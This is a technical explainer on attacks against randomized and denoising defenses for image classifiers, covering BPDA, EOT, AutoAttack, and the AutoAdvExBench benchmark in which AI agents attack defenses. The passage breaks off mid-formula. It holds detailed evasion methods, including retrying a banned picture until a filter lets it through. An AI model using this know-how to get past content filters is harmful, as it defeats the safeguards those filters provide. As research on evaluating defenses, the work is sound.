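# Randomized input-transformation and denoising defenses against adversarial examples, and how each was evaluated

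## Adversarial examples and the idea of transforming the input

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person still sees the same object. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported the problem in deep networks, and researchers have been proposing defenses since. One family of defenses alters the picture before the network classifies it, in the hope of destroying the attacker's change while leaving the object recognizable. Some crop and resize the picture or add noise to it. Others run it through a long series of image filters, mix it with other pictures, or regenerate it with a generative model.

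Most of these defenses choose the alteration at random each time. The two exceptions are the guided denoiser, a separate network that cleans the picture, and feature denoising, which filters the classifier's internal features. Both always treat the same input in the same way, but they belong with the random defenses because they are also meant to remove the attacker's perturbation.

### Loss, gradient and budget

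A picture x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and color channel. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528. The network f turns x into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer. The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the probabilities fit the true label y. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class. This loss is close to zero when that probability is close to 1, and grows as the probability shrinks.

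Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The same method can compute the gradient with respect to the input image, ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses this gradient to change the image so that the loss goes up.

The attacker's change to the input is the perturbation δ, and the perturbation budget ε limits its size. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε caps the change to any single value. Under the ℓ2 norm, it caps the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it across many. The same ε permits very different perturbations under the two norms. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps.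 Changing every value in a 224-by-224 color image by the full 8 steps produces a δ with a Euclidean length of about 12, with values scaled from 0 to 1.

Papers write the same ℓ∞ budget as 8, 8/255 or 0.031, depending on the scale of the pixel values. Euclidean distances are harder to compare because papers normalize them differently. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) divides the length of the perturbation by the length of the original image, while *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) normalizes by the number of pixels.

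### Why small changes are enough

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) begins its explanation of adversarial examples with a linear model, in which the score is a sum of the pixel values weighted by w. A perturbation δ changes the score by Σ wᵢδᵢ. If the attacker adds ε to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from each pixel with a negative weight, every term has the same sign, and the score changes by ε·m·d, where m is the average absolute weight and d is the number of pixels. Each pixel changes by only ε, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its terms tend to cancel, and their expected sum is zero.

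Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Their best-known example changed GoogLeNet's label for a picture from "panda" to "gibbon" with ε = 0.007, about the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image can store. Szegedy and colleagues had already found the contrast with random noise in experiments on handwritten digits. Tuned perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51% even though the digits were hardly readable.

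### One step, many steps, and a choice of target

The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from this argument is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method computes one gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. This gives the worst possible ℓ∞ perturbation for a linear model and an approximation of it for a deep network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation that works.

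Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵏ, y)) )

The projection Π returns the picture to within the budget. For ℓ∞, it clips every value to within ε of the original. For ℓ2, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε whenever it is longer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better. The clustering is good evidence for this on the ordinary networks they studied, but little evidence for it on defenses that make the gradient noisy or remove it.

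Mądry and colleagues also warned about weak attacks, citing a reported accuracy of 70% under FGSM at a budget of 0.7. An attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform gray rectangle, so the 70% could only reflect the weakness of the attack. Two other iterative attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. Several early evaluations of transformation defenses used them.

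All the formulas so far describe untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label t in advance and lowers the loss for it, which in the one-step case gives x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)). Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so a defense tested only against them has passed the easier test. Athalye and colleagues still preferred targeted attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because an untargeted attack there can succeed with a mistake as small as labeling a German shepherd as a Doberman.

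### Adversarial training, the standard comparison

The most direct response to these attacks is to train on them. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed FGSM examples into the training of a digit classifier, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control they trained on random noise of the same size, which left the error at 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Mądry and colleagues put the idea in its general form, in which training looks for the weights that solve

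min over weights of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, their network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its clean accuracy was 87.3%, and its robust accuracy was 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD and 56.1% under FGSM. The difference between the two robust accuracies shows how much the result depends on the attack used to measure it.

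So the method lowered clean accuracy by about eight points and still failed on more than half of the attacked pictures. It also took much more computation. Mądry and colleagues ran seven PGD steps on each training picture before every weight update, which requires roughly eight gradient computations where ordinary training needs one. They also found that small networks lacked the capacity to learn the task at all. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations gives only limited protection against other kinds. But Athalye and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 defense again and did not overturn the original claims, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists adversarial training among three classes of defense that have proved resilient. Because of this record, transformation defenses are usually compared with it.

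### The common form of the defenses

Transformation defenses promised protection at a much lower price. In place of f(x), the defended system computes f(t(x; θ)), where t is a transformation and θ stands for its settings. If t is a rotation, θ is the angle. A random defense has a probability distribution p(θ) and takes a fresh draw from it whenever it classifies a picture. Many take several draws, θ₁ to θₙ, and combine the results. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, average the probabilities:

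gₙ(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ softmax( f(t(x; θᵢ)) )

The system chooses the class with the highest average. The common alternative is a majority vote, in which each draw contributes only its top label. Sitawarin and colleagues found that averaging worked better in their tests. Either way, the system runs the network n times per picture. With few draws, it may label the same picture differently from one run to the next, so every accuracy figure for such a defense is an estimate. Sitawarin and colleagues repeat each measurement ten times and give a confidence interval.

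The guided denoiser fits the same formula, with θ fixed and a single pass. Feature denoising applies the transformation t inside the network. If f₁ is the part of the network before t and f₂ is the part after it, the system computes f₂(t(f₁(x))).

Transforming the input is appealing because, in the linear model, the attack depends on each δᵢ having the same sign as the weight at its position. Shifting the picture by a few pixels pairs each δᵢ with a different weight, so the terms start to cancel, much as they do for random noise. The shifted picture still shows a panda, and image networks generally tolerate such shifts. Guo and colleagues made this case for cropping and rescaling, which change the position and scale of the perturbation. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, similarly argued that iterative attacks overfit to one network,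 and that resizing or padding probably destroys the specific structure they produce. Their defense needed no retraining and almost no extra computation.

A second argument for transforming the input is that, if the transformation is random, the attacker must choose a perturbation before it is drawn. Guo and colleagues argue that the attacker must then find one perturbation that works for the whole distribution of transformed pictures, which is harder than fooling the network on one. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues describe the idea that such randomness makes attacks harder as a common belief, and they dispute how much harder it makes them.

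There were reasons to doubt this argument from the beginning. Adversarial examples are less finely tuned to one network than the argument requires. Szegedy and colleagues perturbed digits to fool one network and fed them to a smaller one, which misclassified 20.3% of them but made no errors on digits with random noise of a larger standard deviation. A perturbation that still works on a different network may well still work after a crop. The intuition about exact positions also applies only to a perturbation that the attacker computed without the transformation. An attacker who knows p(θ) can include the transformation in the computation, for instance by averaging gradients over many draws (expectation over transformation, EOT) or by replacing a step that has no gradient with a differentiable substitute (backward pass differentiable approximation, BPDA).

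### What the attacker knows

Whether a defense works therefore depends on who is attacking it. A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats it as part of the defense, because without one no experiment could properly refute the defense's claims. Four kinds of attacker recur in the evaluations.

| Attacker | Has | Lacks |
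|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | The classifier, with its weights and gradients | Any knowledge that a defense is in place |
| Transfer | Another model on which to compute the adversarial example | The internals of the target |
| Query | The target's answers to pictures of the attacker's choice | The internals of the target |
| White-box | The classifier, the defense and the distribution p(θ) | The coming draw |

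The rows cannot be strictly ranked. A query attacker knows less about the classifier than an oblivious attacker does, but sees outputs produced with the defense in place, and so can adjust the attack to a transformation without identifying it. Some query attacks need the target's class scores, while others need only its final label. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

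Published papers use the standard labels inconsistently. Guo and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the model's architecture and weights but is unaware of the defense, which is the oblivious attacker in the table. In one passage they call the same setting "white-box". NIST uses "gray-box" for any partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attack by complete access to the target model and does not mention the defense, whereas Athalye and colleagues require full access to both the model and the defense. From here on, "white-box" has the table's meaning, even where the original paper used a different term.

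The white-box attacker matters most for judging a defense, because a deployed system should not depend on its design staying secret. Guo and colleagues themselves appeal to this rule, known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs's principle, when they criticize other defenses. But a white-box attack can still be weak if it uses standard PGD and ignores the defense's randomness, and its failure would reveal little about the defense. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defense after that defense is fully specified.

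## How to test a defense that is random or has no gradient

A defense that spoils the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture makes PGD fail, even if the picture has as many adversarial examples within the budget as before. Athalye and colleagues call the gradients of such a defense obfuscated. They treat this as a special case of gradient masking, the older name for any lack of useful gradients. Masking can also arise in training, when a network ends up with weights whose gradients point the wrong way. Obfuscated gradients follow from the way someone built the defense, whether or not the designer intended them. They come in three kinds:

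- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The defense contains an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or its arithmetic is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change with every draw, so a gradient computed on one draw is a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, as in defenses that run a generative model many times over to clean the picture. Computing the gradient means multiplying the derivatives of all the steps. If each of 100 steps shrinks the gradient by a tenth, about 0.003% of it is left at the end. If each step enlarges it by a tenth, it grows nearly 14,000-fold.

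Each kind has its own remedy, and an attacker can combine the remedies when a defense has more than one of these problems.

### Replacing a missing gradient: BPDA

Rounding is the simplest case of a shattered gradient. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels for each value. Some defenses reduce this to 3 bits, which leaves the eight levels 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, in the hope that rounding will wipe out a small perturbation. As a function, the rounding is

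g(x) = round(7x) / 7

and its graph is a staircase. The values 0.39, 0.40 and 0.41 all become 3/7, or about 0.43. On every step of the staircase the derivative is zero, and at the seven jumps between steps it does not exist. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture is the network's own gradient multiplied by the derivative of g, so it is zero for every pixel. PGD takes the sign of zero and never moves the picture. An evaluator who stopped there would report that the attack had no effect at all.

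Yet the attacker can still change what the network sees. A pixel value of 0.35 is just below the jump at 2.5/7, or 0.357, so adding 0.01 raises the rounded value from 0.29 to 0.43. Suppose the attacker adds 8/255, or 0.031, to every value in the picture, and the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. About 22% of them cross a jump, and each of those rises by 1/7, or 0.143, after rounding. The average change is therefore 0.22 × 0.143, or 0.031, the same as before rounding, but it is concentrated in fewer pixels.

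Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) makes use of this. One step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Run the real defense forward. Round the current picture x to get z = g(x), feed z to the network and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z in the usual way. The network itself is differentiable, so this works.
3. At the rounding step, use the derivative of a differentiable substitute in place of the true derivative. If the substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, the derivative is 1 and the gradient for z serves directly as the gradient for x.
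4. Take a PGD step on x, the unrounded picture, return it to within the budget, and start again from the first step with the real rounding.

In symbols, the attacker uses

∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), computed at z = g(x)

The identity is a sensible substitute whenever g(x) ≈ x. This holds for most defenses that clean an image, because the cleaned image must look enough like the original for the network to recognize it. Athalye and colleagues used the identity against both bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. Each step is only roughly right, since most pixels do not cross a jump. The errors average out over many steps, and the attack generally needs more steps than on an undefended network.

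Some defenses change the form of the input so much that the identity function does not work as the backward-pass approximation. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each hard jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. The encoding's designers had tested it with their own attack, which left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. BPDA left 0% at the same ε and 1% at half that ε.

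The substitute belongs only in the backward pass, because an attacker who also uses it in the forward pass is attacking a different model. Athalye and colleagues found that using it in both passes made their attack many times less effective on thermometer encoding and completely ineffective on PixelDefend, a defense that changes the picture to make it more likely under a generative model.

BPDA can also help where a gradient exists but is useless, as in a long cleaning loop. Alternatively, the attacker can use reparameterization, writing the image as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function whose outputs the cleaning loop g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attack then searches over z and needs no gradient through the loop.

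### Averaging over the draws: EOT

A random defense needs a different remedy, because its gradient exists but belongs to a draw that will not come back. The attacker cannot know the coming draw, but can aim at the average over all of them:

F(x) = E[ f(t(x; θ)) ] = Σ p(θ) · f(t(x; θ))

with the sum running over the possible settings θ. The probabilities p(θ) do not depend on x, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Hence

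∇F(x) = Σ p(θ) · ∇ₓ f(t(x; θ)) = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x; θ)) ]

The gradient of the expected class score or expected loss equals the expectation of the gradients over the transformation's random settings. The attacker can estimate it by drawing k settings, computing the gradient through the transformation and the network for each, and taking the mean. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). If the transformation is also non-differentiable, the attacker can use BPDA to approximate the gradient for each draw, then average the results as in EOT.

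A two-pixel picture shows the effect. Let the score of the true class be 3x₁ − x₂, and let the defense swap the pixels in half of its draws, which changes the score to 3x₂ − x₁. The attacker wants to lower the score and may change each pixel by up to 0.1. The gradient is (3, −1) without the swap and (−1, 3) with it, so the average gradient is (1, 1).

| Perturbation | Change in score, unswapped | Change in score, swapped |
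|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, +0.1), from the unswapped draw alone | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| (−0.1, −0.1), from the averaged gradient | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Without the defense, the attacker could lower the score by 0.4. With it, the best single perturbation for both draws still lowers the score by 0.2, so the randomness halves the attack's effect.

How much the swap protects a picture depends on its margin, meaning how far the score can fall before the classifier gives a wrong answer. If the margin is 0.1, the averaged attack succeeds in every draw. If it is 0.3, the averaged attack always fails, while the attack on a single draw still succeeds half the time. If it is above 0.4, the picture was safe even without the swap. The swap therefore helps pictures with margins between 0.2 and 0.4, but they remain exposed to an attacker who can try more than once.

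The example also shows why ordinary PGD does so badly against a random defense. If PGD computes the gradient on one fresh draw at each step and keeps only the sign, it moves the pixels in the direction (−, +) or (+, −) with equal probability. It goes back and forth and never takes the step (−, −) that works in both draws. The attacker has to average the gradients from several draws before taking the sign. Averaging two draws per step gives the right signs half the time, and averaging ten gives them 89% of the time. Real transformations have far more than two possible settings, and the number of draws an attacker needs varies between defenses. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step were enough for one of the random defenses they studied.

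Sampling a defense's randomness ten times per attack step makes each step take ten times as much computation. Athalye and colleagues do not count this as protection. They write that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

### Signs that the attack is at fault

An evaluator who sees a high robust accuracy has to find out whether the defense is strong or the attack is weak. Athalye and colleagues list five observations that point to a weak attack:

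- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. Many steps should find at least as much as one, so the iterative attack has probably become stuck.
- A transfer or query attack does better than a white-box attack. The white-box attacker knows everything the others know and more, and can only do worse if the gradients are misleading.
- An attack without any limit on the perturbation falls short of 100% success. An attacker who may replace the whole picture can always change the answer.
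- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses. They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- A larger budget does not bring more success. Every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a large one.

These checks take little effort, and published results sometimes already contain the evidence. The thermometer encoding paper reported that, combined with adversarial training, the defense kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples computed on another model. The second attack had less access to the defended model yet lowered accuracy more, which should not happen if the white-box attack is effective. An attack using BPDA lowered accuracy to 30%.

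The five checks can catch bad evaluations, but Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that a defense can pass them all and still have masked gradients. One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but to prove the claim, the defender has to show that no attack within the threat model can succeed.

### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined the defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) to find out how common the problem was. Nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and seven of those relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye's team broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, under the threat model set in each defense's own paper.

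| Defense | Problem with the gradients | Images | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues) | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
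| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The rows can't be read as a ranking because the datasets and perturbation budgets differ. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is much easier than CIFAR-10, and ImageNet is much harder. Cascade adversarial training, which trains one network on adversarial examples from another, was tested with half the budget used for the other CIFAR-10 defenses. Its designers had already reported about the same low accuracy because they had tested it with a strong attack.

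Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero. Its designers tested it with too weak an attack, a single step along the gradient of a single random draw, which is the kind of step that fails in the two-pixel example. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step and reduced accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031. They also had to fix a numerical problem, because the defense divided by numbers very close to zero and this made the gradients explode.

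PixelDefend claimed 46% accuracy at ε = 0.031. It ruled out an attack on the whole system because the gradients vanished and the attack would take too much computation, but BPDA avoided both problems.

The attack on Defense-GAN was only partly successful. This defense replaces each picture with the nearest one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures. A perfect version of the defense would leave these unchanged and so have no robustness. The actual defense searches for the nearest picture by gradient descent and often misses it, and these errors disrupted the attack. An attack using BPDA succeeded 45% of the time. The remaining protection came from the search errors, which are a poor basis for a defense.

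Seven out of nine is a high share, but the sample is small and comes from a single year of one conference. It also includes local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure for detecting adversarial examples whose inventors told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defense. The comparison with adversarial training is more informative than the count. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training reduced accuracy under attack to 30%, from close to 50% with adversarial training alone. Its designers had trained the network only against their own weak attack.

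### Counting success when the answer varies

A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer for the same picture, but a random defense may not, so an evaluator has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Let p be the probability that the system mislabels a given attacked picture on one try. If the system combines several random draws into one answer, one try includes all of those draws.

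The most common measure is the average of p over all the pictures, which is the expected error rate when each picture comes in once. Athalye and colleagues also used a measure much harder on the attacker. For the two stochastic defenses in their study, they counted a success only if the classifier was wrong in 10 tries out of 10, which has probability p¹⁰. Random resizing and padding still ended at 0%, and stochastic activation pruning stayed below 10%. The opposite choice is to count a success if the classifier is wrong at least once in k tries:

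1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| p on one try | Wrong in 10 of 10 | Wrong at least once in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | practically 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | practically 100% |
| 99% | 90% | practically 100% |

The same attack on the same picture can thus look like a near-total failure or a near-certain success, so a robust accuracy for a random defense means little until the reader knows how the evaluator counted successes. An attack that succeeds even under the 10-out-of-10 rule is strong evidence against the defense, but surviving an attack under that rule is only weak evidence in the defense's favor.

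When an attacker can try again, for example by uploading a banned picture until a filter lets it through, the right measure is whether the defense is wrong at least once. If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.1, an attacker who tries 20 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The attacker needs no new computation between tries and only has to notice when one has worked.

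Retrying also changes which attack is best. For the two-pixel picture with a margin of 0.3, the averaged (EOT) attack never succeeds, but the attack on a single draw succeeds with probability p = 0.5 on each try and 97% of the time within five tries. An evaluation that uses only EOT can therefore miss the danger from an attacker who retries.

The same average p can mean different levels of danger, depending on how the errors are distributed across pictures. If the defense fails on every picture with probability p = 0.1, 20 tries raise the attacker's success rate from 10% to 88%. If it always fails on one picture in ten and never on the rest, the success rate stays at 10% however often the attacker tries. Repeated tries don't help against a deterministic defense either, because p is 0 or 1 for each picture.

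In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) compared random defenses with deterministic versions of the same defenses, made by resetting the random number generator to the same seed before each picture. On a single try, the two versions are equally accurate on average. On repeated tries with the same picture, the deterministic version gives the same answer, while the random version gives the attacker another chance each time. Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in.

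They measured the effect on randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. For each CIFAR-10 test picture, they classified 100,000 noisy copies, grouped the results into votes of different sizes, and calculated how often at least one vote would be wrong as the number of tries grew. The simulated attacker only resubmitted the same picture, without optimizing a perturbation. Accuracy fell below the deterministic version's at every vote size they tried, including the 100 copies used in the original defense.

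A white-box attacker can learn a fixed seed and then knows every draw in advance. Lucas and colleagues therefore also ran PGD against three defenses, each with and without a fixed seed. For randomized smoothing, the difference in robust accuracy disappeared once the vote included about five noisy copies. They conclude that the benefit comes from combining several answers near the original picture and does not require unpredictable noise. Results were also nearly identical with and without a fixed seed for a defense that adds noise and then refines the picture with an energy-based model, a network that scores how plausible a picture is.

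The third case from Lucas and colleagues, DiffPure, fits their argument less well. DiffPure adds noise to the picture and removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise. When the defense alternated between two fixed noise patterns, accuracy rose to 83%, and with three it matched the fully random version. Lucas and colleagues take this to mean that most of the robustness comes from the denoising.

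But an attacker who knows the three patterns can average the gradient over them exactly, so they are hardly unpredictable. The recovery more likely happened because the attack worked poorly against noise that changed from one evaluation to the next. If so, the 88% is due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defense.

Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness helps against query attacks, and that randomized smoothing loses its mathematical guarantee when the seed is fixed. They recommend that designers of a random defense also supply a deterministic version for testing.

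An evaluator can search such a version by brute force. The whole space around a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, too many to search, so Lucas and colleagues choose a slice of one to six dimensions through the picture. They test every point on a grid within the budget and run PGD in the same slice. If the grid search finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none, the gradients are misleading. This method is a systematic version of the random-sampling check from 2018.

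The test was tried on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defense that keeps only the largest values in each layer and was already known to obfuscate gradients. On an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts found every vulnerable picture that any method found. On the defended network, a single run of PGD found 63% of the vulnerable pictures, PGD with 20 restarts found 91%, and the grid found 95%. In slices of six dimensions, the grid found all of them and PGD with 20 restarts found 83%. The test can expose a bad gradient, but it cannot show that a defense is safe, because six dimensions are a tiny part of the input's 3,072.

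### AutoAttack and its stopping rule

Many of the failures described so far came from attacks that someone had set up badly, with too few steps or the wrong step size. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 to take these choices out of the evaluator's hands. It is now the standard tool of RobustBench, a public benchmark for robust classifiers, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes. The standard version runs four attacks in sequence:

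- PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that the program halves whenever progress stalls.
- The same PGD aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss that depends on the ratios of differences between logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this loss unchanged. The cross-entropy does not have this property, and its gradient can vanish when the logits are very large.
- An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
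- Square Attack, a query attack that changes random square patches of the picture and keeps the changes that help. It needs no gradient, so it can succeed where the other three fail because of masking.

A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Athalye and colleagues had already recommended this way of counting. If one attack succeeds on half of the pictures and a second succeeds on the other half, each alone leaves 50% accuracy, but a real attacker would use whichever attack works on each picture and leave 0%.

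To save time, AutoAttack stops testing an image as soon as the model mislabels a perturbed version of it, and passes only the remaining images to the next attack. This is sound only for a deterministic model, where a perturbation that fools the model once will fool it every time. Suppose an attack on a random defense has made no real progress, and each candidate it tries has a 5% chance of fooling the system. Over 100 steps, the chance that at least one candidate succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. AutoAttack then records a success and stops, even though the perturbation it found fails 19 times out of 20.

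Stopping an attack at its first success can make the measured robust accuracy wrong in either direction. If the evaluator accepts the recorded successes, the robust accuracy is too low for an attacker with only one try. If the evaluator classifies the saved images again with new random draws, most are classified correctly and the robust accuracy is high, but only because the attack stopped before it had optimized anything. It is better to let the attack run to the end, choose among the candidates by their average result over many draws, and then measure the chosen one on new draws.

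AutoAttack has a separate version for random defenses, which keeps only the PGD attacks and averages the gradient over 20 draws. Averaging gives better attack directions, although 20 draws may be too few for a defense whose transformations vary widely. Neither version includes BPDA. If a defense uses rounding, the evaluator still has to write a substitute for the rounding step by hand, so a standard suite is a minimum test and does not replace an adaptive attack.

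### Can the testing be automated?

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is one reason weak evaluations keep appearing. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this work. The benchmark gives an AI agent (a language model that can write files and run code) the source code of a defense, a working version of the defended classifier, a perturbation budget and 1,000 pictures. The agent must return a perturbed version of each picture. Grading only requires classifying the returned pictures and checking that they stay within the budget, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST.

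Carlini and colleagues filtered 612,495 papers, automatically and manually, down to 211 sufficiently different defenses with public code. They could not get most of that code to run within a few hours, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 exercises from a self-study course by Google researchers, which reimplement published defenses as simply and clearly as possible. An agent breaks a defense if it pushes accuracy below half of the clean accuracy. This rule is fairly lenient toward the attacker, since a defense that falls from 90% to 44% counts as broken. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues would narrowly count as unbroken, because it keeps slightly more than half of its clean accuracy under attack.

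The agent works through four tasks in order. It gets the classifier to run, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM to see whether the gradient is of any use, and then extends the attack to many steps. In the first published results, the best model on the real code was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which broke 11 of the 51 defenses:

| Task | Defenses completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Classifier runs correctly | 31 |
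| Differentiable version | 22 |
| FGSM works | 13 |
| Iterative attack succeeds | 11 |

Random defenses caused trouble at the first task. The outputs of the agent's version of the classifier did not exactly match the original's, and the agent failed to realize that its solution was correct. At the second task, the usual obstacle was a non-differentiable operation with no obvious substitute, which is the problem that BPDA addresses. In one case the agent wrote a substitute gradient that was the sum of the input pixels, which was nonzero but did not help find adversarial examples. When a defense had a gradient that was useless for an attack, the agent never found the fix. Some failures had nothing to do with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it.

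Scores rose within months. In the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses and 79% of the exercises, and an ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises, nearly as many as Opus 4, but only 13% of the real defenses. Success on the tidy exercises was therefore a poor guide to success on real defenses. These models are now well behind the best available, so 37% is better read as a lower bound on what agents can do today.

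The score is also imperfect evidence about the defenses themselves. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some defenses or used poor settings, so a break in the benchmark does not refute the original paper. A failed attack is even weaker evidence that a defense works, because many failures came from outdated software. A model may also have seen a published attack on one of these defenses during training, although giving the early agents the attack paper did not noticeably improve their results.

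Automated attacks are still a useful first test, especially since the early agents spent only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense. *Claudini* (2026), a study of agents that design attacks on language models, proposes such attacks as the minimum that any new defense should withstand.

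## Random crops, resizing and rebuilt images

Guo and colleagues tested five transformations on ImageNet. Cropping, rounding pixel values and JPEG compression were simple baselines. The other two rebuild the image, one from half of its pixels and the other from patches of other photographs.

### How the five transformations work

The cropping defense cuts 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels out of a 224-by-224 picture and enlarges each to 224 by 224. It then classifies all 30 and averages the predictions. Each square covers 16% of the picture and can lie in 135 × 135 = 18,225 positions. Enlarging it stretches the perturbation by a factor of about 2.5.

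Bit-depth reduction is the 3-bit rounding described earlier. JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, writes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each wave. It rounds the finer waves more coarsely, and much of a faint perturbation tends to be in those waves. Guo and colleagues compressed at quality 75 out of 100. Neither method uses randomness.

Total variation minimization discards half of the picture and fills it in again. For every pixel value, the defense tosses a coin X and keeps the value if X = 1. It then looks for a smooth picture z that agrees with the kept values of the input x:

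min over z of ‖X ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z), with λ = 0.03

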